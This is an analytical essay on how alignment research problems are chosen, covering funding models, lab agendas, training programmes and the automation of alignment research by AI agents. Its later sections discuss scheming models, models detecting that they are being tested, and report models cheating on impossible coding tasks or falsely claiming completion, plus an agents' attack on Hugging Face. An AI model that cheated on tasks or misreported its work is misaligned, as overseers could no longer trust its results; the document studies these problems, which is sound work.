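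Polanyi preferred universities to appoint the most distinguished scientist they could attract, whatever the specialty. Manchester had done this with four physics professors in a row, each from a branch that was rare at the time. He claimed that the Royal Society had proved that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the way science grows by itself. The episode proves much less, because the specialist committees had no money to offer and no power over universities, and at least one member thought the exercise pointless from the start. It does suggest that even eminent specialists find it hard to name neglected subjects on request.

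### Does the jigsaw fit alignment?

The analogy assumes that researchers can see each other's results. Alignment researchers mostly can, because they post papers and early ideas online. But frontier labs keep some methods private, and MIRI kept most of its later research private. Open publication also doesn't guarantee that people in neighbouring areas work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. They counted shared authors as connections, so researchers in the two areas may read each other's work more than this suggests.

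Seeing a result is also less useful in alignment than in a jigsaw, where everyone at the table can tell whether a piece fits. Researchers looking at a new method for overseeing AI systems may disagree about whether it helps solve the problem. If they can't tell, they may all build on a result they have misjudged.

Polanyi's other assumption is that each person knows best where they can contribute. Researchers usually do know more than a distant official about their own skills and area of the field. But Polanyi's helpers also want to finish the puzzle. If somebody paid them for each piece they placed, they would crowd around the faces and buildings, where pieces are easy to match, and leave the plain blue sky until last. Each would be choosing well for themselves, but the puzzle would take longer than necessary if the sky is slow work that someone should have started early. Funders who reward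 visible results give alignment researchers roughly the same incentive.

Fehér objects that even if the analogy works, it shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. To argue that it does harm, Polanyi uses a different analogy, comparing science to a living organism that outside interference can damage. Fehér also points out that Polanyi's case depends on a sharp distinction between pure and applied science, which Polanyi supports with examples but doesn't prove. In Polanyi's view, applied science has goals that come from outside it, so society can direct it without damage. He also allows for emergencies in which scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest. Alignment has an outside goal and may be an emergency, so Polanyi's argument may not apply to it.

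The atomic bomb shows how the two kinds of organisation can complement each other. No planner told Einstein to work on relativity or the discoverers of nuclear fission what to look for. But once physicists understood fission, central direction produced a weapon in a few years. In July 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory gave up on its planned design for a plutonium bomb, in which reactor-made plutonium would have gone off too early. Within weeks, its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, a design that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium. No group of independent researchers could easily have changed course so fast. But the laboratory had an alternative partly because the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion since 1943, when many of his colleagues doubted it would work.

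Whether alignment needs a planner may therefore depend on what kind of problem it is. Researchers who think existing methods mostly need testing, combining and improving have good reason to want coordinated projects with large budgets. Those who think the field still lacks its basic concepts should worry more about planners, who would have to choose among ideas that nobody understands yet. Even researchers who want coordinated projects would need a way to tell when a design had failed. The physicists at Los Alamos could tell by measuring their plutonium.

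### Choosing by merit or by lottery

Most public funders of science let researchers propose projects, then have other experts pick the best. This is close to what Polanyi wanted. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that experts tend to reject highly original projects, and that losing one of these does far more harm than funding some poor ones, so he suggested choosing projects at random.

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* tests both ideas by adding a funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's simulated landscape, where each square represents a project and higher squares are more important. Each grant lasts two to seven years. When it ends, the researcher hands over the result, moves to the best neighbouring project and competes for another grant against newcomers from random parts of the landscape. About one application in five succeeds. The paper compares five funding rules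 over 50 simulated years.

| Rule | Who gets the money |
|---|---|
| Merit | The most important projects among those similar to earlier work |
| Lottery | Applicants chosen at random |
| "Triage" | Half by merit, half by lottery among unfamiliar projects |
| Past funding | Only people the funder has supported from the start |
| Perfect foresight | The projects that are really the most important at the time |

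The merit rule represents expert review by reviewers who judge perfectly, but only within two squares of a project already tried. Avin based this limit on a study of real grant reviews, in which scores dropped steeply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

The importance of projects also changes during the simulation. A finished project has nothing left to discover, and a major discovery makes similar projects less novel and opens up a new hill elsewhere. Under these conditions, on landscapes of 10,000 squares or more, the lottery produced more important results in total than the merit rule. Triage also did well. Even a funder with perfect foresight did only about as well as the lottery and triage on large landscapes, because it knew which projects were important when it awarded a grant but not which would become important later.

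The result depends on how far reviewers can see. With a range of two or three squares, the lottery beat the merit rule, but its advantage shrank as the range increased. Triage kept its lead over the merit rule at four or five squares. With only five runs for each rule, small differences are unreliable.

One assumption that favours the lottery is that all of Avin's researchers are equally able, so choosing at random never wastes money on someone who can't do the work. Some real funders, such as New Zealand's Health Research Council, have reduced the risk of such waste by holding a lottery only among applications that pass a check. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* gives the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants as another example of partly random funding.

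The other assumption matters more for alignment. Avin's model places newcomers at random points on the landscape, which he accepts is probably unrealistic because training and contacts influence what people propose. In alignment, many newcomers learn their topics from mentors. If the same few mentors trained all the applicants, a lottery would mostly choose among popular topics. A funder who wanted to explore would also have to recruit applicants from elsewhere.

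AI systems could narrow the range of proposals further. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes how Dashun Wang, Yifan Qian and their colleagues analyzed proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main public funder of medical research. Proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding, and they were also more similar to projects the NIH had already funded. Cautious researchers may use AI more, so this doesn't prove that AI made the proposals conventional. If it did, many applicants could make the same mistakes because they had used the same few models.

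### The price of changing a scientist's topic

A funder can also name a topic and offer money to anyone who will work on it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists respond when the NIH does this. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier work, then looked at who applied.

Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity to a request was roughly 100 times larger than the effect at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) summarizes a draft of the paper, in which Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which he considered a small difference, took four times the usual funds. He put the increase at $1 million a year, which implies a rise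 from about $330,000 to $1.33 million. The published abstract describes the amount only as substantial.

These figures show that a funder who announces a neglected topic will hear mostly from people whose work was already close to it. If hardly anyone is close, as in agent foundations, the funder may get very few good applications. But the figures don't show that directing research is a mistake. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

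Getting an alignment researcher to switch problems probably costs less than getting a biologist to switch. Many alignment researchers need only computing time and a salary, while a biologist may have a laboratory full of equipment and staff for one kind of experiment. Alignment also recruits so many newcomers that a funder can influence people who have no specialty to give up. Applying for a grant could change what people work on even when they don't win it, because a researcher who has spent weeks planning a project may go on to do it with other money.

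### Paying people through failure

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied a funder that does almost the opposite. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints biologists for five years at a time and lets them change direction whenever they like. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists it drops get two more years of reduced support. Ordinary NIH grants fund projects that the scientist has described in detail, usually with early results, and a scientist who has little to show at the end may not get another.

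An invented example shows why this could affect what scientists attempt. A standard method produces 5 useful results in each of two periods. A new method has a 30 per cent chance of working. If it works, it produces 12 in each period. If it doesn't, the scientist gets nothing in the first period and can return to the standard method for the second. The expected totals are

standard method: 5 + 5 = 10

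new method, if funding continues after a failure: 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 5 = 10.7

new method, if funding stops after a failure: 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 0 = 7.2

Trying the new method is better for science, but a scientist who will lose their grant after one bad period should avoid it.

Azoulay and his colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators, appointed in the mid-1990s, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. They weighted the prizewinners so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. The Hughes investigators went on to publish 39 per cent more papers than expected, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their own earlier ones, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. The subject terms attached to their papers also changed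 more.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of patience, because Hughes investigators also received more money and prestige, and the institute may have spotted promise that didn't show up in their earlier publications. Everyone in the study was already outstanding, so the results give a funder good reason to offer long-term support to a researcher with an excellent record, but less reason to do the same for a newcomer. Most alignment researchers are fairly new.

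The study weakens any simple contrast between central planning and independent choice, because it suggests that a single funder can fund independent work. One institution controlled the money and chose the scientists, yet they apparently explored more than scientists who could apply with a new project every few years.

### Who pays for alignment research

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of alignment research. In February 2025 it asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety, ranging from ways to make models ignore their safety training to new plans for aligning superintelligence. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and said it could spend much more if it received enough good applications. Applicants began with a statement of up to 300 words, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks.

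Both the funding and the choice of topics were central, but the researchers designed and ran their own projects. The funding was fast by the standards of public science. The list could draw attention to neglected problems, but Myers's evidence suggests that most applicants came from nearby topics. At his figure of $1 million a year per scientist, even $40 million a year would move only 40 people to topics close to their own. A small staff also wrote the list, so any problem they overlooked was missing for every applicant. The open invitation for new plans reduced that risk, provided the staff could recognise a good plan unlike the ones they knew.

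Britain's AI Security Institute launched a different kind of fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. Governments, charities and companies contributed £15 million for grants of up to £1 million each. By February 2026 the total had risen to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and the fund had chosen its first 60 projects. The institute had broken alignment into questions for specialists in fields such as computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science. This fits the evidence on how hard it is to change fields, because a game theorist can work on alignment with most of their existing knowledge. Specialists could also find approaches that people trained in machine learning would miss. But they depend on the institute to divide the problem correctly, and if it has left something out, their combined answers won't solve it.

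ARIA, another British government agency, went further towards central planning. It committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's proposal for solving his thirteen problems, and put him in charge. A director with that budget can pay different teams to build parts that fit together, which independent researchers would struggle to arrange. But if the plan rests on a mistaken assumption, all the parts may fail.

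### Several judges

Other funders divide their decisions among several people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several advisers to estimate how much good each applicant would do with more money. It combines their estimates so that a project can get funding even if only one adviser is excited about it. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million in grants, most of them related to AI.

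How a funder combines its judges' decisions matters more than how many judges it has. Suppose three judges each approve 60 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of poor ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Who must approve | Good projects funded | Poor projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 60% | 20% |
| At least two of three judges | 65% | 10% |
| Any one of three judges | 94% | 49% |

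A majority vote among three judges mainly keeps out poor projects, while letting any one judge approve a project mainly saves good ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 applications are good. The second rule funds about 3 more good projects and 35 more poor ones than the first, or about 13 extra grants for each extra good project. Gillies would consider this worthwhile if a rare success is valuable enough, while Polanyi would object that it encourages cranks. If all three judges think alike, both rules fund the same projects and the extra judges make no difference.

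This arrangement is better at finding neglected problems than at supporting work on them for long. A project that only one adviser liked may lose its funding if the next round has different advisers. A funder could solve this by letting advisers make longer commitments, but that would leave less money for new ideas.

### Companies that choose

A frontier lab can set the agenda more directly by hiring people for particular teams. Its managers can move staff to an urgent problem within days and give them computing power that few outsiders could afford. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced new priorities in December 2025, and Anthropic's did so a year later. Managers' power to redirect staff also makes shared errors more likely, because a whole team may move at once when its managers are wrong.

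Labs also influence which problems outsiders choose. In January 2025 an Anthropic team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems it wanted others to study. Google DeepMind set out its own approach later that year. According to Arb Research, OpenAI had no public alignment agenda in 2025, although one of its researchers had published personal views. A student who hopes to work at a lab has a clear reason to choose a problem from its list, even if the lab offers no funding.

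The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows the attraction and the weakness of relying on an employer. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In December 2023, OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2025, Arb Research listed several other safety teams at OpenAI but no named successor to Superalignment.

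Few public funders would have committed so much to one problem so quickly, and none of the evidence shows that the four-year plan was bad. But researchers can place little reliance on a long-term commitment that their employer can withdraw after ten months. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar work there, which he could not have done if one organisation had run all alignment research.

### How topics reach newcomers

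Training programmes influence the research agenda less visibly. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, and planned to have 120 fellows and around 100 mentors in summer 2026. Applicants choose mentors whose work interests them, mentors select from those applicants, and the project usually comes from the mentor's area. A group of 120 equals about a sixth of a field of 700 people, though not all fellows do technical research or stay in the field.

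With so many mentors, no single person decides what newcomers learn. But the programme's organisers choose the mentors, and established specialties can supply the most of them, as they do with university supervisors. The organisers could offset this by reserving places for mentors in small specialties, and newcomers would give up little by working with them. They could hardly protect researchers from the need for quick results, because a fellow has only a few months to produce something that will impress an employer or funder.

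Lists of problems reach people whom nobody funds or trains. The most influential early one was probably *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by six researchers who mostly worked at Google and OpenAI. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

1. It might knock over a vase because its task mentions only cleaning.
2. It might cover up a mess to earn its reward.
3. Its owner might not have time to check everything it does.
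4. It might try something dangerous while learning.
5. It might behave badly in a building unlike the one where it trained.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned a worry about future machines into questions that machine-learning researchers could study with their usual tools. Roytburg and Miller credit it with defining a technical agenda for AI safety. Its five problems did not include interpretability, although co-author Chris Olah did more than almost anyone to establish that specialty. Polanyi could have used this as an example of a researcher pursuing important work that a good list had left out.

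Later lists were longer and involved more people. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) named 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies research that rival companies and countries would all gain from sharing.

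A document like this can help governments agree on what to fund, and its many contributors are less likely to have overlooked a whole area than six people are. But it is a poor way to find neglected problems. Participants can most easily agree to include each other's subjects, and a list that covers nearly everything does little to help a researcher choose. The Royal Society's committees had a similar difficulty in 1945. A smaller group with a definite opinion will write a more useful list if the opinion is right, but its list will do more harm otherwise.

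### Many researchers, few backers

Several hundred people choosing projects at some 70 organisations look like a distributed field. They look less distributed if most of them need the approval of a few funders and employers. Economists measure this sort of concentration by adding up the squares of each body's share. If *s*ᵢ is the share of the field's money that comes from funder *i*, then

effective number of funders = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

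In a hypothetical field, one funder supplies half of the money, three supply 10 per cent each and ten supply 2 per cent each. The field has 14 funders, but the effective number is 3.5. If the three medium-sized funders rely on the largest one's judgement, the effective number falls to about 1.6.

Nobody seems to have calculated this for alignment, and it would be difficult because the bodies overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI employ alignment researchers and contributed to the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS and funded Arb Research's catalogue, which many newcomers use to learn what the field contains. One funder's view of the field can therefore reach a researcher through several channels that look independent, though this doesn't show that anyone has distorted the agenda.

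Polanyi would ask whether the funders follow the opinion of researchers or replace it with their own. This is hard to tell in alignment, because many grantmakers used to be researchers, and they consult the people they fund, who have reason to agree with them. The argument for this arrangement is that somebody who reads every application can see gaps that no single researcher can, and can fill them without waiting for the rest of the field to agree. A large funder can also afford to support people for ten years, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does for some biologists, whereas a small one may need to show its donors results.

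The best argument for more funders is that nobody knows which view of alignment is correct. A researcher whom one funder wrongly rejects can continue if another judges the project independently. Researchers in some specialties have more alternatives than others. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian AI institutes and several companies as funders of work on unlearning, which had only 10 to 50 full-time staff. An interpretability researcher can also apply to several labs and start-ups. MIRI's agent foundations researchers had few obvious places to go when they left in 2024. Decisions about which work to support may be fairly decentralised in popular specialties but close to centralised in small ones, where researchers are most likely to need a second opinion.

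## When AI does the research: problems whose answers can be checked

Until recently, funders and employers mainly had to decide which problems a small number of people should work on. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now add a large supply of labour. They do the most to make problems tractable when the answers are easy to check.

### Difficulty and checkability

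Checkability is how easily and reliably people can tell whether a proposed answer is correct. It is separate from difficulty, which is how hard the answer is to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can write the claim "this model will not deceive its developers", but checking it requires knowing how the model behaves when it has a reason to deceive them and expects to get away with it.

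Suppose that one attempt at a problem costs *g*, checking it costs *c*, and each attempt has a chance *s* of being right. If the check is reliable, the average cost of a correct answer is

(*g* + *c*) / *s*

In this invented example, a researcher's attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while an agent's attempt costs $100 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

| | Each check costs $100 | Each check costs $5,000 |
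|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $50,500 | $75,000 |
| Agent | $2,000 | $51,000 |

Using the agent cuts the cost of a correct answer by a factor of 25 when checks are cheap, but only by about a third when they are expensive. If a check passes every right answer but also 20 per cent of wrong ones, only 36 per cent of the agent's accepted answers are right, compared with 56 per cent of the researcher's.

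Mathematics shows how far AI can go when answers are checkable. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much computing time a certain logic problem needs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that month, in "The Exponential Time Refutation", that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. These problems were among the hardest in the field, but a program can check each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Mathematicians don't need to trust the AI or know how often it failed. They only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant.

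A safety claim lacks these advantages. It concerns how a real system will behave in situations that nobody can list in advance, so it can't be proved from axioms. Researchers have to infer the answer from tests, and how strong that evidence is depends on who chose the tests and how many they tried. Mathematical work on alignment has the same weakness when it is applied to real systems. A program could check Garrabrant's proof that there can be a market no fast trader exploits, but it could not check whether developers need such a market to direct an AI system.

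Mathematicians also make mistakes when they work informally, but they can often settle them quickly, because there is little left to argue about once somebody points out an error such as a wrong sign. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company revised fourteen manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

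### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much coding agents help the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

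Success also varied by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that the rise in success since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers give them, as well as improvement in the agents.

These figures show that agents help more with some tasks than others, but checkability can't fully explain the difference. Agents usually failed to write the code that runs a model, even though programmers can test that code, probably in large part because it is difficult to write.

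Other evidence bears more directly on judgement. According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that leading agents struggle when a project has no fixed goal, though it calls the finding tentative. The limits of what agents can do may therefore keep shifting.

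AI agents speed up checkable work more than judgement, and this has two opposite effects on problem choice. Someone who applied the importance, tractability and neglect formula to each kind of work separately would favour checkable work, because its tractability has risen most. But suppose a project needs 50 weeks of checkable work, such as coding experiments, and 50 weeks of judgement, such as deciding what the experiments imply about stronger systems. If agents make the checkable work 50 times as fast and the judgement 1.5 times as fast, the project takes about 34 weeks, 33 of them spent on judgement. Speeding up the checkable work further would save at most one more week. When a project needs both kinds of work, people should move towards the part that agents help with least, as Peirce's rule for complementary knowledge implies.

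OpenAI appears to have moved people towards safety work. The workweeks its researchers contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area it tracked. The company linked this to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The count doesn't measure how much of the added work was judgement.

### Questions that follow the data

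Agents may also favour some problems when they choose for themselves. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a coding agent the broad area of applying new technology to problems in society, and let it choose a question, carry out the study and write a paper. In each of five runs, the agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions. It had to revise or discard any whose answers it couldn't check against public records, and it asked another AI model to criticise the best five. A third model repeated the analysis before the agent revised its paper.

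The agents wrote 77 questions in nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage. The five runs had no access to one another, but all of them listed the same AI-processed satellite data, and four of the five finished studies used it. The last two studies also used the same American wetland inventory. Fujimura suggests that once somebody has set the area, an AI researcher concentrates on questions with open data.

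The instructions probably caused some of this convergence, because they required a recent technology with public outputs and answers that the agent could check. Fujimura tested only one setting and one research model in these runs, so the study can't separate the model's preferences from the effects of the procedure. It is still relevant to alignment, since a cautious developer would probably give agents similar instructions.

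Small changes in the wording of an agent's instructions may greatly change the questions it chooses. During development, Fujimura replaced a restriction to computer science with a hint about using open data on problems in society, and 14 of the next 15 questions concerned society. In an earlier run, 7 of 15 questions were about compression, storage and similar topics, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. Other parts of the system also changed between runs, so these are not controlled comparisons. But if the wording did cause these shifts, someone who writes one sentence for thousands of agents could influence a field's agenda as much as a large funder does.

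The five papers also show what an automatic check can miss. The reviewing model reproduced every draft's numbers but found problems with the interpretation. In one study, scrambled data produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the abstract still presented the change as a finding. The agent corrected this after the review. Two other AI reviewers rated the final papers fairly high for correctness but low for novelty and generality. No human experts had yet judged the papers.

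People who use AI tools may be drawn to data in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

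To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread. Batches of AI papers were 4.63 per cent less spread out than batches of other papers. They were narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of some 200 smaller fields. Scientists who followed up on AI papers also engaged with one another 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to research moving towards the areas with the most data.

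AI papers are still a tiny share of the total, so the 4.63 per cent figure does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63 per cent fewer topics. Scientists who were already successful may also have been more likely to adopt AI, although the gains in output remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, not agents that can run a whole project, so the result is better evidence about how rewards work than about what today's agents will do. A tool that brings individual scientists more papers and citations can spread quickly even if it makes the field's work less varied.

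Some areas of alignment have plenty of data and others have almost none. An agent can run thousands of tests on how often a model refuses harmful requests, but there is no dataset of safe superintelligent systems. If funders reward visible output, agents could strengthen the selection that Wentworth described, because researchers working on checkable problems would have even more output to show.

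### Three ways to evaluate alignment research

*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines this problem. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they have a clear measure to improve, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. In "normal science" (he uses the phrase more loosely than Kuhn did), they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can make predictions and run further experiments. In conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle a question, so they can only think and argue about it.

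Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, including experiments on model organisms and interpretability. He is fairly optimistic about automating that work, because scientists have a good record of evaluating physics and biology. Companies will also want to automate other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems. Conceptual alignment research includes theories of agency, descriptions of how AI could cause harm, and overall arguments that a system is safe. He is less confident that people could tell good AI-written work of this kind from bad, because philosophers and political thinkers have disagreed about comparable questions for centuries.

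Answers to some problems can become easier to check as AI systems develop. Researchers once discussed deception by AI systems mostly in theory, but they can now test some of those ideas on real models. Conceptual work could be easier to automate than experimental work in one respect, because agents don't have to wait for experiments.

People can also judge research by the process that produced it. A scientist who can't follow a colleague's argument may still trust it because the colleague is honest and has usually been right. To trust an AI in the same way, people would need evidence that its good behaviour on work they can check carries over to work they can't.

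### How honest agents could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute are less optimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe, and argue that the plan could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong answer even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

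Their argument starts from the plan's need for an accurate estimate of the chance that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so agents must work on proxies, and somebody must judge how much evidence each result provides about scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "fuzzy task", one without clear criteria for success. They think people's judgement on the hardest fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed, so both human research and research by agents trained on human judgement will contain mistakes that nobody notices.

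The next premise is that an agent's mistakes are harder to find than a person's. Training rewards an agent for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that judges miss, a case of Goodhart's law. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that this is a test. Agents may produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too advanced for anyone to follow.

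Agents' mistakes may also be correlated, because many agents share the same training and internal settings. Even if each paper is sound given its assumptions, people can go wrong when they combine the papers. Suppose developers begin with an even chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers each report a favourable result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

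(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

which is a chance of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If it is false, a scheming model would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. The odds are then

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

or a chance of about 9.2 per cent. The true risk is more than ninety times what the developers think, although no agent lied and no paper misreported its results. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would not bring the risk below 9.1 per cent.

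The last premise is that alignment researchers can't rely on later experience to correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and experiments eventually helped to change their minds. If developers release a dangerous system because of a similar mistake, they may not get a chance to fix it. Agents would therefore have to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time.

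Bowkis and colleagues have some evidence for the premise about mistakes. When developers gave impossible coding tasks to models from spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29 per cent of the time. But people can still catch many such errors easily. The claim that AI errors will become harder to find than human researchers' errors is a prediction, and better reviewing could prove it wrong. Human researchers also share assumptions, as the interpretability researchers who adopted the theory of superposition did.

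They suggest two main remedies. Developers could train agents on research tasks with known answers and learn to predict when the skill carries over to fuzzy tasks. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts for people to check, as in AI debate, though existing methods don't include a way to recombine parts that share uncertainties. Researchers could test both approaches on projects that finished after a model's training data ended, since the answers exist but the model hasn't seen them. They could also ask one group of agents to hide errors in a set of papers and another to find them.

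### Carlsmith's case for trying

Carlsmith accepts that automation could fail, but he thinks the alternatives look worse. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while alignment depends on a few slow human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time unless developers hold back.

He proposes an intermediate goal of building AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could do that alone, they could also build these systems first and then get their help with the rest. The approach may even work where people alone would fail. This is a good argument that such a route exists, but it doesn't show that people would know when they had reached the intermediate goal, and Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be misled about that.

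Carlsmith proposes starting with experimental work, which people can evaluate fairly well, and using it to improve how they evaluate everything else. Thousands of automated experiments could show which forms of debate help people reach correct answers, or which interpretability tools reveal deception. He is cautiously optimistic that people could reach the intermediate goal without major conceptual advances that they can't test, though he agrees the final safety argument will be partly conceptual.

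The disagreement therefore depends on how much untestable judgement the research requires before the agents are trustworthy. If it requires only a little, human researchers can supply it while agents run experiments. If every experiment depends on many small judgements, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, flaws could enter the evidence before anyone assembles it. Carlsmith also warns that agents could fail for practical reasons, because alignment has few experts and few finished examples for them to learn from.

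### Returning to abandoned problems

Easier research could also broaden the range of problems scientists study by letting them attempt ones they once had to drop. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) studied biologists after July 2021, when AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, suddenly gave them hundreds of thousands of predictions. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. The economists have found no similar shift so far in early drug development.

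AlphaFold gave researchers a starting point that had been expensive to get, for neglected proteins as well as popular ones. This may explain why it broadened research, while Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI were concentrated on fewer topics. Agents could do something similar for alignment by building software and test models and summarizing earlier work for specialties with few researchers. A newcomer to agent foundations might then need less time to learn the mathematics, and a small team could check more ideas.

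Faster work would also let researchers screen for tractability while rejecting fewer worthwhile projects. In the earlier example, a researcher who stopped after four weeks would abandon 64 per cent of them. If agents fit five times as much work into those four weeks, and each fortnight's worth of work at the old pace still has an independent 20 per cent chance of showing something convincing, the figure falls to about 11 per cent.

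The benefit would be largest where slow but checkable work had made a problem look hopeless. Soares expected work such as Garrabrant's to take a century. If the slow part is proving theorems, agents that made the work 20 times as fast would cut that to five years. But in MIRI's work on corrigibility, researchers also had to decide what a good definition would be. An agent can prove that a definition has certain consequences or find a case where it fails. If neither the agent nor the researcher can tell whether the definition describes an AI system that would accept correction, they could keep proving correct theorems about the wrong definition.
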